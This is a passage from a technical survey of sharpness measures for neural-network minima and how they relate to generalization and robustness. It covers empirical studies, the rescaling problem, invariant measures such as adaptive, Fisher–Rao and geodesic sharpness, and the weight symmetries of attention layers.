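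Opazo required a delay of at least 3,000 steps relative to the control. On modular addition, none of the runs that generalized were delayed that long, and three others still hadn't generalized after 100,000 steps. These experiments show that the regularizer lowers accuracy, but Opazo concludes that they leave open whether relative flatness in its full definition is necessary for generalization.

### Sharper networks on shifted data

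Andriushchenko and colleagues looked for the predicted relationship in large collections of trained networks. They measured worst-case adaptive sharpness, which allows larger changes to larger weights, using both the raw logits and logits divided by their spread.

The first collection contained 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, with test errors between 21.8% and 37.2%. The shifted data were artistic renditions, sketches, and photographs that earlier classifiers tended to misclassify. With raw logits, the flattest networks tended to have the highest error on both ordinary and shifted images. With rescaled logits, the main difference in sharpness was between networks trained with dropout or stochastic depth, which randomly switch off units or layers, and networks trained without them. That division did not match the differences in error.

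The second collection consisted of CLIP, a model trained on a very large set of captioned images, and 71 versions of it fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings. Sharpness did not predict which networks had the lowest error on ordinary ImageNet images, but sharper networks consistently did better on all three shifted datasets.

Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute this to the learning rate. A high learning rate tends to produce a flatter network, but it also changes more of the features that CLIP learned from its broader data, which work better on unfamiliar images. The result shows that networks can do well on shifted data without being flatter than other networks. It doesn't suggest that sharpening a network would help, because sharpness here is probably a sign of how little fine-tuning changed the model.

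In a language task, sharpness did not predict robustness. Fifty copies of BERT, fine-tuned with different random seeds, were similarly accurate on ordinary examples, but their error rates on one set of unusual sentence pairs ranged from 45% to 95%. The rank correlation between sharpness and error never exceeded 0.04.

The ImageNet networks had not necessarily reached a minimum, which makes their worst-case sharpness harder to interpret. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10, and kept only those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets trained with the same augmentation settings, sharper networks had higher test error. When they pooled the groups, the rank correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 for one version of the measure and −0.36 for the other. For the transformers it was −0.68 with raw logits, so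 flatter networks usually did worse. The pattern was even less clear for corrupted images.

### A narrower gap between two circles

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, propose that sharpness reflects how precise a function the network has to learn. They trained small networks to separate two classes of points on concentric circles. They enlarged the inner circle in steps, from a single point to nine tenths of the outer circle's radius, and trained 100 networks at each size.

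Every network classified all the training and test points correctly, but sharpness increased as the gap narrowed. This was true when sharpness was measured by relative flatness and by the Fisher–Rao norm, which combines the slope of the loss with the size of the weights. A network can therefore generalize perfectly at a comparatively sharp minimum.

The experiment is less damaging to the hypothesis about robustness. If the circles have radii of 1 and 0.9, each point has a neighbour of the other class 0.1 away, and no classifier can protect both points against shifts longer than 0.05. When the inner circle is a single point, that limit is 0.5. The networks became sharper as the gap between the circles narrowed and the task allowed less robustness, which fits the hypothesis. Each gap also has its own training data, and so its own loss surface.

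### Sharper networks on corrupted images

Mason-Williams and colleagues then tested real images. They trained ResNet-18, VGG-19 and vision transformers with and without augmentation, SAM and weight decay. For each combination they trained ten networks, using the same ten sets of starting weights and orders of training data throughout. These are the averages for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Relative flatness (higher is sharper) | Fisher–Rao norm |
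|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 72.0% | 58.6% | 35 | 0.03 |
| Weight decay | 100% | 72.1% | 58.6% | 60 | 0.07 |
| SAM | 100% | 79.4% | 66.3% | 75 | 0.11 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 100% | 80.2% | 67.1% | 89 | 0.13 |
| Augmentation | 99.0% | 88.6% | 68.8% | 2,903 | 3.94 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 97.7% | 90.8% | 71.4% | 4,971 | 5.57 |

The most robust network is also the sharpest, by a factor of more than 140 in relative flatness. However, the augmented networks fit their training images less closely, and relative flatness in the last layer rises when predictions are less certain. SAM alone is a clearer counterexample because its networks still reached 100% training accuracy. They were sharper than the baseline by both measures but 7.7 points more accurate on corrupted images.

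Most of these gains come from higher accuracy in general. Corrupting the images lowers accuracy by 13.4 points for the baseline, 13.1 for SAM and 19.8 for augmentation. The sharper networks classify more corrupted images correctly, but they don't lose noticeably less accuracy.

The other architectures gave mixed results. With VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, augmentation and SAM together raised relative flatness from 7 to 1,609 and accuracy on corrupted images from 64.3% to 71.3%. On CIFAR-100, SAM alone made VGG-19 sharper and about a point less accurate on corrupted images. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, SAM quadrupled relative flatness, but accuracy on corrupted images stayed at 54.8%. Augmentation raised that accuracy to 64.1%, but the network trained with it reached only about 74% accuracy on its training images, so it was probably far from a minimum.

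Relative flatness was also a poor way to identify useless networks. ResNet-18s trained on completely random labels had a relative flatness of 47, so they were flatter than the SAM networks in the table. Their Fisher–Rao norm, which takes the correct labels into account, was 283.

### Necessity within one training setup

These results contradict the claim that no robust network is sharp, both for relative flatness and the Fisher–Rao norm on corrupted images and for adaptive sharpness on shifted data. One could keep the claim by setting the threshold for "sharp" above the most robust network's value, but then a ResNet-18 with a relative flatness of almost 5,000 would count as flat.

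A weaker claim is that a network loses robustness if it becomes sharper while the training method stays the same. The unregularized ResNet-18s that Mason-Williams and colleagues trained with different batch sizes and learning rates support it:

| Batch size | Learning rate | Relative flatness | Test accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.001 | 34.6 | 72.0% | 58.6% |
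| 128 | 0.001 | 27.9 | 76.7% | 63.0% |
| 256 | 0.01 | 16.6 | 83.8% | 70.8% |
| 128 | 0.01 | 8.8 | 85.0% | 72.0% |

All four reached 100% training accuracy, and those at flatter minima were more accurate on corrupted images. Accuracy fell by between 13.0 and 13.7 points from clean to corrupted images in every case, so the advantage was again in general accuracy. The table also does not show that flatness caused this advantage, since the learning rate and batch size may affect accuracy in other ways.

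The pattern also depends on which training setting changes. When Mason-Williams and colleagues increased SAM's radius from 0.05 to 0.25, relative flatness (where higher values mean a sharper minimum) rose from 75 to 4,876, and accuracy on corrupted images rose from 66.3% to 68.5%. A radius of 0.0025 gave a flatter minimum and slightly better robustness than the baseline. In the CLIP collection, higher learning rates went with flatter minima, as they do for ResNets trained from scratch, but also with worse results on shifted data.

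The counterexamples concern corrupted and shifted images, and sharpness is always measured on the ordinary loss, so they don't settle whether adversarial robustness requires a flat robust loss. Stutz and colleagues found the clearest support for that relationship.

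## How rescaling weights changes sharpness but not the network

Sharpness depends partly on the sizes of a network's individual weights, and some changes to those sizes leave every output the same. The last section's comparisons of networks by sharpness did not account for this.

### Scaling one layer up and the next one down

A rectifier satisfies max(0, αz) = α·max(0, z) for any positive α. Multiplying one layer's weights by α therefore multiplies everything the layer passes on by α, and dividing the next layer's weights by α cancels this exactly. Dinh and colleagues derived the effect on the Hessian. Whatever the weights w₁ and w₂ of the two layers are, the loss at (αw₁, w₂/α) equals the loss at (w₁, w₂). Differentiating both sides twice gives

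H(αw₁, w₂/α) = D · H(w₁, w₂) · D

where D is a diagonal matrix with 1/α for each weight in the first layer and α for each weight in the second. Curvature within the first layer shrinks by a factor of α², curvature within the second grows by α², and the mixed terms stay the same. A minimum with any curvature at all has some in at least one layer, so a suitable α makes the trace and the largest eigenvalue as large as one likes.

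Moving the two-weight network f(x) = a·max(0, bx) from (a, b) = (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) leaves its output at max(0, x) for every input. But the second derivatives of the loss at a minimum are 2b² and 2a², so the trace of the Hessian rises from 4 to 200.02.

| a, b | Trace (also the largest eigenvalue) | Largest rise in loss from a weight change of length 0.1 | Rise in loss when x goes from 1 to 1.1 |
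|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 4 | 0.021 | 0.010 |
| 3, 1/3 | 18.2 | 0.092 | 0.010 |
| 10, 0.1 | 200.02 | 1.00 | 0.010 |

The last column is an attack on the input, and it does the same damage in every row.

Rescaling also changes sharpness measured within a fixed radius instead of at a point. At (10, 0.1), a change of 0.1 can bring b to zero, which makes the network's output zero. Dinh and colleagues generalize this by shrinking one layer until the length of its weight vector equals the radius, so that the region searched includes a network with a constant output. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's original definition instead measures the volume of the low-loss region. The strip of low loss around the curve ab = 1 has infinite area, and Dinh and colleagues prove that the low-loss region has infinite volume for rectifier networks in general, so all minima are equally flat by that definition.

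They also consider storing the weights in different coordinates. Suppose a program stores u, the cube root of a, and computes a = u³ from it. At a = b = 1 the network is the same as before, but its output changes three times as fast with u as with a, and the trace is 20 instead of 4. Inputs have this problem too, since preprocessing an image changes the gradient with respect to it. Attack budgets avoid the problem because researchers have agreed to state them in pixel brightness, but there is no agreed unit for weights.

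### Weights that feed into BatchNorm

Most modern image networks allow an even simpler rescaling. BatchNorm, a common normalization layer, subtracts each channel's mean over the batch and divides by its standard deviation. Doubling the weights that feed into it doubles both the signal and the standard deviation, so the factor of two cancels. *Norm matters* (2018) points out that the size of a channel's weight vector therefore has no effect on the output, and no other layer has to compensate.

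For weights w that one can scale freely in this way, L(cw) = L(w) for every positive c. Differentiating twice gives

H(cw) = H(w)/c²

so curvature falls with the square of the weights' size. Rescaling between rectifier layers can't bring the trace of the two-weight network below 4, because 2(a² + b²) is lowest where a and b are equal. Under normalization there is no such floor, and one can make the same network as flat or as sharp as one wants.

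Stutz and colleagues rescaled the weights of their adversarially trained ResNet-18, in which every convolutional layer feeds into BatchNorm. The largest Hessian eigenvalue of the ordinary loss was 1,990. Doubling the convolutional weights lowered it to 505, and halving them raised it to 7,936. Both changes are close to the factor of four that the formula predicts. Robust error was 62.8% in all three cases.

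Which weights can be rescaled without changing the network's outputs depends on the normalization that follows them. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017) notes that LayerNorm, the usual choice in transformers, cancels a change of scale only if the change applies to the layer's whole weight matrix, whereas BatchNorm cancels it channel by channel. The output layer usually has no normalization after it, according to *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset* (2024), so scaling its weights changes the logits.

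In *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers*, Lyu, Li and Arora (2022) propose a direct fix for networks whose loss stays the same when all the weights are scaled together. Their measure, spherical sharpness, is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after the full weight vector is rescaled to length 1. They modified a VGG-11 to have this scaling property and trained it on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent and weight decay. It fitted the training set after about 680 steps. Over the next 47,000 or so steps, spherical sharpness kept falling and test accuracy rose from 69.1% to 72.0%. Their theory predicts that the ordinary largest eigenvalue hovers around 2 divided by the learning rate during such a phase, so someone who tracked only that number would miss the flattening. Spherical sharpness needs one eigenvalue computation, like the ordinary version. But it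 corrects only for the overall scale, so doubling the weights of a single layer still changes it, even though BatchNorm cancels the effect of that doubling on the network's output.

### Perturbations relative to a layer or a filter

The other repairs change the set of weight perturbations. Stutz and colleagues, for example, limited each layer's perturbation to a fixed fraction of the length of that layer's weight vector. On the three versions of their ResNet-18, worst-case sharpness was 6.48, 6.49 and 6.50, and average-case sharpness was 1.21, 1.27 and 1.36. They attribute the differences to randomness in the measurement. The correction requires no computation beyond the usual search for a bad perturbation.

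Measuring the radius relative to each layer's length removes the effect of rescaling whole layers, but not of rescaling single units. For example, a hidden layer with two rectifier units, each with one incoming weight of 1, has length 1.41, so at a relative radius of 0.1 it can move by 0.14. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the outputs unchanged, but the layer's length is now 10.05 and it can move by 1.005. That is enough to reduce the second unit's incoming weight to zero, even though the rescaling didn't change that unit. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, exclude layer-wise scaling from their method because such scaling fails their test for invariance.

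Filter normalization is finer, because it moves each filter, the set of weights that computes one channel, by a fraction of that filter's own length. Kwon and colleagues credit the idea to Li and colleagues (2018), who used it to draw comparable pictures of loss surfaces but did not prove that it removes the scaling problem. It does remove the free scaling of channels that feed into BatchNorm. It only partly cancels the rescaling of a single unit, although Kwon and colleagues say that it cancels every such rescaling. Dividing a unit's outgoing weights by 10 changes just one part of each filter in the next layer. A filter with weights (1, 1) becomes (0.1, 1), but its length drops only from 1.41 to 1.005, so at a relative radius of 0.1 the permitted change is as large as the smaller weight.

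How much this matters in practice is unclear. Stutz and colleagues plotted their loss surfaces both ways and saw little difference. The surfaces looked somewhat flatter with filter normalization, but mainly because the same nominal radius produced shorter steps than under the other scheme (21.5 on average, against 33.1).

### Elementwise adaptive sharpness

Kwon and colleagues' main proposal, adaptive sharpness, lets each individual weight move in proportion to its own size:

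S(w) = max over ‖δ/|w|‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + δ) − L(w)

The division is weight by weight. Andriushchenko and colleagues give a short proof that rescaling can't change this number. Let c be a list of positive factors, one per weight, such that multiplying each weight by its factor leaves the network unchanged, whatever the weights are.

1. At the rescaled weights cw, the search covers every δ with ‖δ/(c|w|)‖ ≤ ρ.
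2. Write δ as cδ′. The condition becomes ‖δ′/|w|‖ ≤ ρ, the same as at the original weights.
3. The loss becomes L(cw + cδ′) = L(c(w + δ′)), which equals L(w + δ′) because c never changes the network.

Both searches therefore cover the same losses and find the same maximum.

At a minimum, for a small radius ρ, S is about ρ²/2 times the largest eigenvalue of a corrected Hessian, in which the entry for weights i and j is H_ij·|w_i|·|w_j|. At (10, 0.1) the Hessian has entries 0.02, 2 and 200. The correction multiplies these by 100, 1 and 0.01, so every entry becomes 2, just as at (1, 1). The largest eigenvalue is 4 at both points.

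This removes all the rescalings discussed so far, whether of layers, single units or BatchNorm channels. It is also affordable. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that 20 steps of gradient ascent were typically enough to find the worst perturbation. The gaps are elsewhere:

- A weight of exactly zero can't move at all. Kwon and colleagues add a small constant to every weight's size to keep the method stable, which makes the invariance approximate.
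- Biases can also shift without changing the output. To remove that freedom, Kwon and colleagues show, one has to give biases a fixed range, and then their scale matters again.
- Vision transformers often use GELU, a smoothed rectifier, for which scaling is only roughly harmless. Doubling an input of 1 and halving the result gives 0.98, while GELU of 1 is 0.84.
- Changing the stored coordinate from a to u still raises the value from 4 to 20.

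Adaptive sharpness still depends on the scale of the logits. Transformers also have symmetries that mix weights with one another, and rescaling each weight by its own factor cannot correct for them. *Hide & Seek* (2025) studies these symmetries.

Researchers disagree about whether the sharpness score that Keskar and colleagues used in 2016 already had this property. Stutz and colleagues call it scale-invariant, and Kwon and colleagues count it as a special case of adaptive sharpness. Dinh and colleagues say their argument applies to it, and they are right, because the score lets each weight move by ε(|w| + 1), and the 1 stays fixed when the weights are rescaled. With ε = 0.1, the loss of the two-weight network can rise by 0.19 at (1, 1) and by 1.77 at (10, 0.1).

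### The Fisher–Rao norm

Liang, Poggio and colleagues (2017), in *Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks*, took a different route and looked for a quantity that depends on the weights only through the outputs. The squared Fisher–Rao norm is

‖w‖²_FR = mean over examples of (w · ∇ℓ)²

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of one example's loss with respect to the weights. It is the squared rate at which that loss changes when all the weights grow by the same percentage. In a rectifier network without biases, such growth simply multiplies the output. Liang and colleagues use this to show that the norm equals a constant set by the network's depth times the mean of (f · ∂ℓ/∂f)², where f is the output. Two networks with the same architecture and the same outputs therefore have the same norm, however different their weights are. It is also very cheap, since it takes one pass through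 the data and no search.

However, the Fisher–Rao norm measures sharpness in only one direction. Petzka, Adilova and colleagues (2020) make this criticism in *Feature-Robustness, Flatness and Generalization Error for Deep Neural Networks*. They prefer relative flatness, which covers every direction within a layer and is unaffected by scaling whole layers. At an exact fit with squared error, the Fisher–Rao norm doesn't measure even that one direction, because each example's gradient is zero. The norm is therefore 0 at (1, 1), at (10, 0.1) and at every other exact fit of any network. Drawing the labels from the network's own predicted distribution, instead of using the real ones, avoids this problem. With suitable Gaussian noise, the squared norm of the two-weight network is then 8 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

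Another problem is that nearly all the weights in a typical ResNet feed into BatchNorm. Scaling up these weights doesn't change the network's output, so they add nothing to the norm. Networks with biases or GELU also fall outside the proof's assumptions, so Mason-Williams and colleagues call the norm invariant only for architectures that meet those assumptions.

### Information-geometric sharpness

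Jang, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *A Reparametrization-Invariant Sharpness Measure Based on Information Geometry*, wanted a measure that would survive any smooth change of coordinates, including the cube root. They measure a step by how much it changes the network's predicted probabilities. The Fisher information matrix F does this conversion: for a small step d, ½ dᵀFd is approximately the divergence between the old and new predictions. Their measure is

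IGS = mean over training examples of gᵢ F⁺ gᵢᵀ

where gᵢ is the gradient of example i's loss (as a row) and F⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of F, a substitute for the inverse that exists even when some directions have no effect. If new coordinates stretch the weights by a matrix Φ, then g becomes gΦ⁻¹ and F becomes Φ⁻ᵀFΦ⁻¹, and the stretching cancels out of the product.

Jang and colleagues compared this rescaling-invariant measure with others by correlating each with the gap between training and test loss. Its correlation was 0.66 on MNIST and 0.61 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.61 and 0.54 for the plain Hessian trace. The correlations for the Fisher–Rao norm, which rectifier rescalings do not change, were only 0.37 and 0.23. Of the two measures that remove the rescaling ambiguity, one therefore predicted the gap modestly better than the trace, and the other predicted it worse.

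The measure is very hard to compute because F has a row and a column for every weight. For a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights, that is more than 10¹⁴ entries. Mason-Williams and colleagues left the measure out of their study because they could not compute it for their networks. Approximations bring back some of the original problem. Fisher SAM, a training method built on the same matrix, keeps only its diagonal, and Jacobsen and Arvanitidis (2025) object in *Monge SAM* that this discards the correlations between weights.

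There is also a problem with the exact formula in large networks. If the network has so many weights that no training example's output gradients are a combination of the others', the gradients cancel and

IGS = sum over training examples of (1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of the correct class. Two networks that are equally confident on every training image would then have exactly the same value, even if one of them is far more robust. Complete invariance has removed the unwanted information about the weights and, in this case, everything else about the loss surface too.

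Researchers are still trying to use geometry to make sharpness independent of rescaling. Jacobsen and Arvanitidis replace F with a matrix built from the slope of the loss, which takes much less computation, and describe the resulting training method as invariant. However, the slope is zero at a minimum, so there their method searches the same round region as ordinary SAM. In their own example, with the loss (1 − ab)², the method moves along the curve of minima to its flattest point. All the points on that curve compute the same function, so an invariant method would not favor any of them.

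*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) defends the Fisher matrix as the canonical way to measure distance, citing a uniqueness theorem from statistics. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) had already argued that invariance is a poor reason to choose it, because any distance measure gives invariant results if it is converted correctly along with the weights. That is true, but it requires knowing the conversion. If we move a network from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1), we can convert the distance measure too and still get 4. But if we are given two separately trained networks, we have no record of a common starting point, so we need a measure that we can compute from each network alone.

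### Ordinary differences in weight size

With very small steps, gradient descent on the two-weight network reaches (10, 0.1) only if the starting weights are already about that lopsided. It keeps a² − b² constant, because the slope along each weight is proportional to the other weight, so a start at (0.5, 0.5) leads to (1, 1). The rescalings that Dinh and colleagues construct prove that sharpness can't determine how well a network generalizes, but they don't show that trained networks differ in this way.

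Much smaller differences are enough to matter, though. A start at (1.5, 0.5) leads to about (1.55, 0.64), where the trace is 5.66, or 41% higher than at (1, 1), for the same function. And in normalized networks the training settings themselves determine the size of the weights. Gradient steps are perpendicular to freely scalable weights, so they always lengthen them, while weight decay shortens them. *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* (2019) describes how the two reach a balance that depends on the learning rate. Setting growth equal to decay gives

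‖w‖² = G·√(η/2λ)

where η is the learning rate, λ the strength of weight decay and G the length of the gradient when the weights have length 1. If everything else stayed the same, quadrupling the weight decay would halve ‖w‖² and double the curvature.

A factor of two in weight size can completely change a network's place in a ranking. These are the networks for which Stutz and colleagues report the largest eigenvalue, together with the two rescaled copies of the baseline:

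| Network | Largest eigenvalue | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Self-supervision | 389 | 57.1% |
| **Baseline, weights doubled** | 505 | 62.8% |
| Adam optimizer | 540 | 57.5% |
| TRADES | 947 | 56.7% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 1,200 | 54.3% |
| MART | 1,285 | 61.0% |
| **Baseline** | 1,990 | 62.8% |
| Label smoothing | 2,484 | 61.2% |
| Batch size of 8 | 3,132 | 58.2% |
| Entropy-SGD | 5,773 | 58.6% |
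| **Baseline, weights halved** | 7,936 | 62.8% |

The baseline is the least robust network in the table. It is the sixth flattest of the nine trained networks, but doubling its weights makes it the second flattest, and halving them makes it the sharpest.

Those two copies are artificial, but Kwon and colleagues measured trained networks without rescaling them. They varied four settings and calculated the rank correlation between sharpness and the generalization gap. Overall, the correlation was 0.17 for ordinary worst-case sharpness and 0.64 for adaptive sharpness. When only weight decay varied, it was −0.30 for ordinary sharpness, meaning sharper networks tended to have smaller gaps, and 0.53 for adaptive sharpness. The negative correlation is what one would expect if stronger weight decay shrank the weights, which raised the curvature, and also improved generalization. When only dropout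 varied, adaptive sharpness did slightly worse than ordinary sharpness, with a correlation of −0.09 compared with 0.10.

Weight size is less likely to explain very large differences in sharpness. In the batch-size experiment by Yao and colleagues, the largest eigenvalue rose about 125-fold. Scale alone could explain that rise only if the large-batch network's weights were about eleven times smaller.

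## Symmetries of attention layers that rescaling corrections miss

The symmetries that mix weights with one another, which adaptive sharpness can't correct for, come from the attention layers of transformers.

### What attention leaves free

A transformer represents a text as a list of tokens, or an image as a list of patches, with a vector of numbers for each. An attention layer lets each token draw information from the others. Write X for the matrix with one row per token. One attention head computes

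softmax(X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ / √h) · X W_V W_O

The query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K turn each token into a query and a key, each a list of h numbers. The dot product of one token's query and another's key gives a score, and the softmax turns each token's scores into weights that add up to 1. The value matrix W_V determines what each token contributes to the weighted sum, and the output matrix W_O converts that sum back to the original vector size.

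The queries and keys affect the output only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. For any invertible h × h matrix A,

(W_Q A⁻¹)(W_K Aᵀ)ᵀ = W_Q A⁻¹ A W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ

so we can insert A between the two matrices and undo it again. The same works between W_V and W_O. Scaling one coordinate up in the queries and down in the keys is the special case where A is diagonal. In a layer with several heads, each head has both freedoms, and reordering the heads changes nothing either, as *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) sets out. Low-rank adapters, a popular way to fine-tune language models, add a product of two small matrices to a frozen weight matrix and have the same freedom.

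Da Silva, Dangel and Oore calculate in *Hide & Seek* that these symmetries make half the weights of a single-head layer redundant. Real layers have many narrow heads, which reduces the share. With the usual BERT sizes (vectors of 768 numbers and 12 heads with h = 64), 98,304 of about 2.4 million weights are redundant, or 4%. Scaling coordinates one at a time accounts for only 1,536 of them.

### A 2×2 example

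Suppose h = 2 and the target for the product of the query and key matrices is the identity matrix. The loss is the sum of the squared errors in the product's four entries. In every row of this table, the product equals the identity, so the loss is zero. Adaptive sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the corrected Hessian, as in the previous section.

| Inserted matrix A | Query matrix (rows) | Key matrix (rows) | Trace of ordinary Hessian | Adaptive sharpness |
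|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 16 | 4 |
| Scaling by 10 and 1 | (0.1, 0), (0, 1) | (10, 0), (0, 1) | 408 | 4 |
| Rotation by 45° | (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, 0.71) | 16 | 2 |
| Shear by 3 | (1, −3), (0, 1) | (1, 0), (3, 1) | 88 | 73 |

Scaling correctly leaves adaptive sharpness unchanged, but the rotation halves it and the shear raises it eighteenfold. After the shear, one entry of the product is 3 − 3 = 0, and changing the −3 by 10% produces an error of 0.3. In the first row, that entry is zero because the weights that produce it are zero, and adaptive sharpness doesn't perturb zero weights. Increasing the shear can make adaptive sharpness arbitrarily large, which is the objection Dinh and colleagues raised against ordinary sharpness.

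### Perturbations that ignore the symmetry

Da Silva and colleagues remove the problem by treating all weight settings that a symmetry connects as a single point. The resulting space is a quotient. In the two-weight network, each curve of constant ab becomes a single point, so only the value of ab is left.

Measuring sharpness in this space requires a rule for the length of a step, called a metric, that gives the same answer at all equivalent settings. It also requires a replacement for straight lines. Geodesics fill this role: they are paths that never turn, as the metric measures turning. Geodesic sharpness is

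S(w) = max over ‖ξ‖ ≤ ρ of L(γ_ξ(1)) − L(w)

where ξ is the starting direction and length, and γ_ξ(1) is the point that the geodesic reaches. The search covers only directions perpendicular to the symmetry, so it wastes no part of the radius on changes that do nothing.

More than one metric qualifies, and *Hide & Seek* tests two. For a query and key matrix, the squared lengths are

scaled metric: tr((W_QᵀW_Q)⁻¹ ξ_Qᵀξ_Q) + tr((W_KᵀW_K)⁻¹ ξ_Kᵀξ_K)

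product metric: ‖ξ_Q W_Kᵀ‖² + ‖W_Q ξ_Kᵀ‖²

The scaled metric measures each matrix's change relative to the matrix itself, much as adaptive sharpness does for individual weights. The product metric adds up the changes that the two steps make to W_Q W_Kᵀ. For a small radius, both metrics give a sharpness of 4 in all four rows of the 2×2 table.

The two metrics also have different geodesics. If the two-weight network starts at (1, 1) and moves in the direction that raises both weights by 10%, both weights end at 1.1 along a straight line, 1.105 along the scaled metric's geodesic and 1.095 along the product metric's. The product ab is then 1.21, 1.221 and exactly 1.2, respectively. The same relative step from (10, 0.1) gives the same three products.

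Adaptive sharpness is a simplified version of geodesic sharpness. If we treat parameter settings as equivalent only when they differ by the scaling of individual weights, the scaled metric measures each weight's change relative to its size. Replacing the geodesics with straight lines, which match them to first order, then gives exactly the formula for adaptive sharpness.

Da Silva and colleagues know of no exact formula for the geodesics in attention layers, so they approximate them by adding a second-order correction to the straight line. The scaled metric also fails if a matrix has redundant columns, so they add a small constant, which makes the invariance approximate. Weights outside attention keep the ordinary adaptive rule, so the combined measure still depends on, for example, the common-row shift of the last layer. The extra matrix operations are small, and da Silva and colleagues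 expect the usual passes through the network to account for most of the computation.

### Stronger correlations, with different signs

Da Silva and colleagues tested the measure on three collections of networks:

- 50 diagonal linear networks, which multiply two weight vectors entry by entry and use the result for linear regression. The true coefficients were 90% zeros.
- 72 vision transformers, all copies of CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings.
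- 35 copies of the language model BERT fine-tuned on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs.

They computed Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. They compared sharpness with test loss for the diagonal networks, and with the generalization gap (here, test error minus training error) for the transformers. A positive correlation means that flatter networks generalized better.

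| Networks | Adaptive sharpness | Geodesic, scaled metric | Geodesic, product metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal networks | −0.68 | −0.83 | −0.86 |
| CLIP on ImageNet | −0.41 | −0.71 | −0.70 |
| BERT on MNLI | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

Geodesic sharpness has the stronger correlation in every row. But in two of the three rows, the sharpest networks generalized best, the opposite of what the flatness hypothesis predicts. Da Silva and colleagues acknowledge this, and accept that the measure's use as a predictor is limited because the sign of the correlation varies between tasks.

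The formulas for diagonal networks suggest one reason for the negative sign. With uncorrelated inputs of equal size and an exact fit, sharpness under the scaled metric is proportional to the square of the largest coefficient. A network with a few large coefficients is therefore sharper than one that fits the data equally well with many small ones. When most of the true coefficients are zero, the sharper network should generalize better.

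In the same special case, sharpness under the product metric depends only on the distance between the learned coefficients and the least-squares solution. The square of that distance equals the training loss minus its minimum, so this sharpness ranks networks only by how well they fit, and all exact fits tie. The tie need not occur in the actual experiment, where the inputs were random. The measure by Jang and colleagues had a similar problem, because it removed so much that it depended only on confidence.

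The correlation for the CLIP networks may be negative because the outcome is the gap between training and test error. A network that fits its training images loosely can have a small gap. It also tends to be less confident on those images, which raises curvature under cross-entropy. Differences in fit could therefore produce a strong negative correlation even if sharpness had no effect on test accuracy. The copies of BERT differ mainly in their random seeds, so their fit probably varies less, and their correlation is positive.

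That positive correlation is modest. All 35 gaps lie between about 10 and 11 percentage points, and with 35 networks, chance alone typically puts the coefficient about 0.12 from zero. The scaled metric's coefficient ranged from 0.21 to 0.28 depending on the small stabilizing constant, and the table shows the highest value.

Da Silva and colleagues also switched off parts of the measure in the BERT experiment. Without the curved correction to the paths, the correlation fell from 0.28 to 0.22 for the scaled metric and from 0.38 to 0.24 for the product metric. Without the new rule for step length, the correlations fell to −0.15 and 0.01, respectively. Most of the improvement therefore comes from measuring steps in a way that respects the symmetry, although the paper's abstract emphasizes the higher-order terms.

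*Hide & Seek* studies generalization and includes no attacked, corrupted or shifted inputs, so its correlations are not evidence about robustness. They do show that the weak results Andriushchenko and colleagues found for transformers came partly from how they measured sharpness. Correcting the measurement made the relationship between sharpness and generalization clearer, but no more favorable to flat minima.

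### Which architecture has which symmetries

A correction has to match the architecture because different architectures have different symmetries. We can reorder the hidden units of any network without changing its function, but this affects neither Hessian eigenvalues nor adaptive sharpness, so it needs no correction. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) explains that scaling a unit's incoming weights up and its outgoing weights down preserves the function only if the activation is homogeneous, like ReLU but unlike GELU. An activation is homogeneous if multiplying its input by a positive factor multiplies its output by a fixed power of that factor.

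Many recent language models use rotary position encoding (RoPE). Attention scores otherwise ignore word order, so RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. The score between two tokens then contains W_Q R W_Kᵀ, where the rotation R depends on how far apart they are. An inserted matrix A cancels only if A⁻¹RA = R for every distance. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) shows that if each pair rotates at its own speed, the only matrices that satisfy this condition are those that rotate and uniformly scale each pair separately. This leaves one angle and one scale factor per pair, or h free numbers instead of h².

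| Architecture | Continuous changes that leave the output the same | Free dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU convolutional network, no normalization | Scaling a channel's incoming weights up and its outgoing weights down | 1 per hidden channel |
| GELU network, no normalization | None in general | 0 |
| Attention without RoPE | Any invertible matrix between queries and keys, and between values and outputs | 8,192 per head at h = 64 |
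| Attention with RoPE | Rotating and scaling pairs in queries and keys; any invertible matrix between values and outputs | 4,160 per head at h = 64 |

BatchNorm adds the free scaling described in the previous section. In a transformer, feed-forward layers usually alternate with attention layers. Wang and Wang (2026) note in *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* that the attention symmetries do not change the feed-forward weights of a GELU transformer.

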